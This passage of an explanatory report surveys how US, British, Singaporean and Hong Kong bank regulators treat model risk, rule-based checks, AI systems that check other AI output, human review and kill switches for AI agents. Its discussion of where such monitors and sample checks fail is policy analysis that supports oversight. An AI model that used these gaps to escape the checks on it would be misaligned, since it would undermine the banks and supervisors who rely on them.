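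Whether the guidance covers a fixed rule can also depend on how the rule was designed. Suppose a bank halts any loan whose repayments exceed 45% of the applicant's income. The rule is outside the guidance if a manager picked 45% as a round number, but the exclusion may not apply if analysts derived the figure from statistics on past defaults, because statistical theory would then underpin the rule's design. The rule might still be too simple to count as a "complex" method. Either way, the bank can't tell from the code alone whether the guidance applies.

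If a check counts as a model, the bank would normally validate it before first use. The bank would assess the design, compare the check's outputs with what happened later, and keep monitoring it. If the bank urgently needs to use a model before validating it, it should consider controls such as limits on the model's use. The same principles apply to a vendor's check, even if the vendor won't disclose its code or data.

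The agencies come closest to addressing common-cause failure when they discuss aggregate risk. They advise banks to consider whether several models rely on the same assumptions, data or methods, and whether anything could affect them all at once. For example, a credit model and a fraud classifier might both read an applicant's income from one faulty database. But the agencies don't limit the risk reduction a bank may claim for a check, as IEC 61511 does, or ask for a measured rate of joint failure. They also discuss this risk only for models, so they leave banks to judge the link between a credit model and a generative check.

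"Independence" in the guidance mostly concerns people. The agencies want "effective challenge" from experts who are objective, competent and influential enough to get things changed. They say the quality of validation depends on its rigour, not on the reviewers' position in the organisation. An excellent outside team could independently validate a check that is not itself independent because it shares every input with the credit model.

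### Guidance that nobody has to follow

The law requires brokers to have pre-trade limits, but a bank that ignores SR 26-2 faces no supervisory criticism for that alone, because the agencies say the guidance contains no enforceable standards. They can still act against violations of law or unsafe practices that result from poor management of models. The agencies expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that the Federal Reserve and the OCC set no size threshold in 2011.

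Banks still have to manage technologies that the guidance leaves out, and the agencies say that each bank's own governance should determine the controls for them. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, a commentary in the trade publication American Banker, accepts that the old framework suited language models badly but objects that nothing has replaced it. It expects examiners to keep asking banks how they test and monitor generative AI. Examiners have some precedent for this, since the old guidance was also nominally voluntary, but the Government Accountability Office concluded that it was a rule.

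The agencies planned to ask the public how they should handle these systems. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, announced a request for information "in the near future" covering generative and agentic AI. CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), a consultancy's analysis from July, still described the request as planned, and the agencies don't appear to have issued it since.

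In the meantime, the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework on 4 November for "super intelligence", the term it uses in place of "artificial intelligence" after a recent executive order. The framework mainly addresses the generative and agentic systems that the April guidance left out. State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks, and Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that the agencies' umbrella group published its own questions and risk tiers in September.

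The OCC ranks systems by what could go wrong and how much authority they have, not by how sophisticated they are. In its example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. By the same reasoning, a fixed rule that automatically freezes customers' accounts could deserve an examiner's close attention, even though SR 26-2 doesn't treat it as a model.

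For more consequential uses, the framework suggests stronger controls and more independent validation. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, adds that a bank may document and test how it would detect a failure, suspend the system and fall back on another process. The bank may also monitor both average performance and rare events that could do serious harm. The framework sets no requirements for banks, but it indicates what an examiner is likely to ask about.

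### Britain, Singapore and Hong Kong

The PRA's model risk principles, in force since May 2024, apply to banks that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. Their definition of a model is broader than the American guidance's and allows qualitative output, so it could cover a language model that labels a letter "misleading". The principles also require people independent of the developers to validate models.

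The PRA also treats fixed rules differently. It says a bank should consider applying the relevant parts of the principles to a deterministic method that is complex and has a material effect on business decisions, even if the method isn't a model. A single $50,000 ceiling would hardly be complex, but a set of 300 interacting lending rules might be, and a British bank would then have to consider testing it much as it tests a model. That seems the better approach for output checks, because one rule can hide a mistake in another even when no statistics are involved.

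QA Financial's *BoE sharpens focus on AI governance and testing in financial services* reports that firms broadly supported the British framework at three discussions with the PRA in late 2025 but raised concerns about applying it to AI. The FCA has taken a more informal route. Its *AI in financial services* (2026) collects examples of good and poor practice from its supervision and its programme for testing AI in live markets.

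In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed AI risk guidelines for all financial institutions, covering generative AI and AI agents. An institution would list its AI systems and grade each one by its possible impact, its complexity and how far the institution relies on it. It would then match its testing, human oversight and monitoring to the grade. A learned check that backs up a careful reviewer would rank lower than the same check working alone, because the institution would rely on it less.

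The Hong Kong Monetary Authority has insisted more on human control. In August 2024, it told banks to keep a person in control of decisions during the early stages of using generative AI with customers, so that the AI's outputs would be accurate and not misleading. But it is also helping banks test the use of one AI system to check the quality of another's output. The second round of its testing programme, announced in October 2025, has 27 projects from 20 banks, and some of the projects include such checks.

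A trial like this lets a bank measure how often the second system misses the first one's errors, which it needs to know because language models often make the same mistakes. The trial doesn't mean the authority accepts such a check in place of a reviewer. The International Organization of Securities Commissions, which brings together market regulators, has also noted members' experiments with "AI as a judge". Shaping Tomorrow's *After Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), a consultancy briefing, reports that the organisation raised concerns about control and accountability at the same time.

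### Officials' doubts about human review

In May 2026, officials from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, questioned how effective human review is as a safeguard. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reports that they consider checking individual outputs an inadequate way to manage the risks of generative AI. They proposed that institutions make someone responsible for the integrity of the whole process that uses the AI, as they would have before adopting AI.

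The Bank had heard similar doubts from the industry. In February, it published a summary of discussions in which firms said that the rise of AI agents challenged the idea of a human in the loop, and that traditional validation "wouldn't be sustainable" as agents multiplied. They preferred testing, monitoring and guardrails tied to outcomes. These were the firms' views, although Shaping Tomorrow presents them as an admission by regulators. The firms have an obvious interest in spending less on reviewers, but they may still be right.

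Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, treated AI agents as a financial stability issue in *Agents of change* (2026), a speech at a European Central Bank conference in June. Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026) reports that she thought it unrealistic for people to review everything agents do, and that the Bank of England was looking at kill switches for trading.

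If a bank's AI agents approve 50,000 small payments an hour, reviewing each one for a minute would take about 833 people working without a break.

A named executive could instead be responsible for the process, with the authority to stop the agents. The executive might cap the total value of payments in any hour and have staff check 300 random payments a day. The cap would limit the loss whatever the cause, as an enforced limit on Knight's account would have done. The sample is a weaker safeguard. It would reveal a widespread fault but could easily miss a rare one, because even if all 300 payments were correct, the error rate could still be just under 1%, or almost 500 wrong payments an hour.

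Naming an executive on an organisation chart doesn't prevent anything by itself, but it may give somebody a strong reason to pay for good checks, which is presumably what the officials want. The FSB took the same approach in June when it consulted on 12 "sound practices" for AI. Investment Week's *FSB outlines guidelines for AI adoption by financial institutions* (2026) describes them as aimed at senior managers. Unlike a pre-trade limit, practices at that level don't specify what any particular check must stop.

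Other supervisors still want people to oversee AI closely. The European Banking Authority has been meeting national authorities to make sure that bankers adequately oversee the tasks they give to AI, including routine back-office ones, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank CEOs’ AI Obsession Collides With Warning From Watchdogs* (2026). The OCC's framework allows a person either to approve each output before it takes effect or to monitor the system with a practical ability to step in, depending on the likely harm, how easily the bank can reverse it and the number of decisions. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported in October that American regulators have also been asking banks whether they can control increasingly autonomous systems.

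The officials' argument is strongest for payments and trades, where decisions are numerous and similar, and a cap on the total can limit the damage. It is weaker for mortgages. A lender makes far fewer of those decisions, each matters a great deal to the applicant, and a cap on total lending does not help someone the software has wrongly refused. Data protection law may also entitle that applicant to have a person look at the case, even if the bank manages the overall process well.
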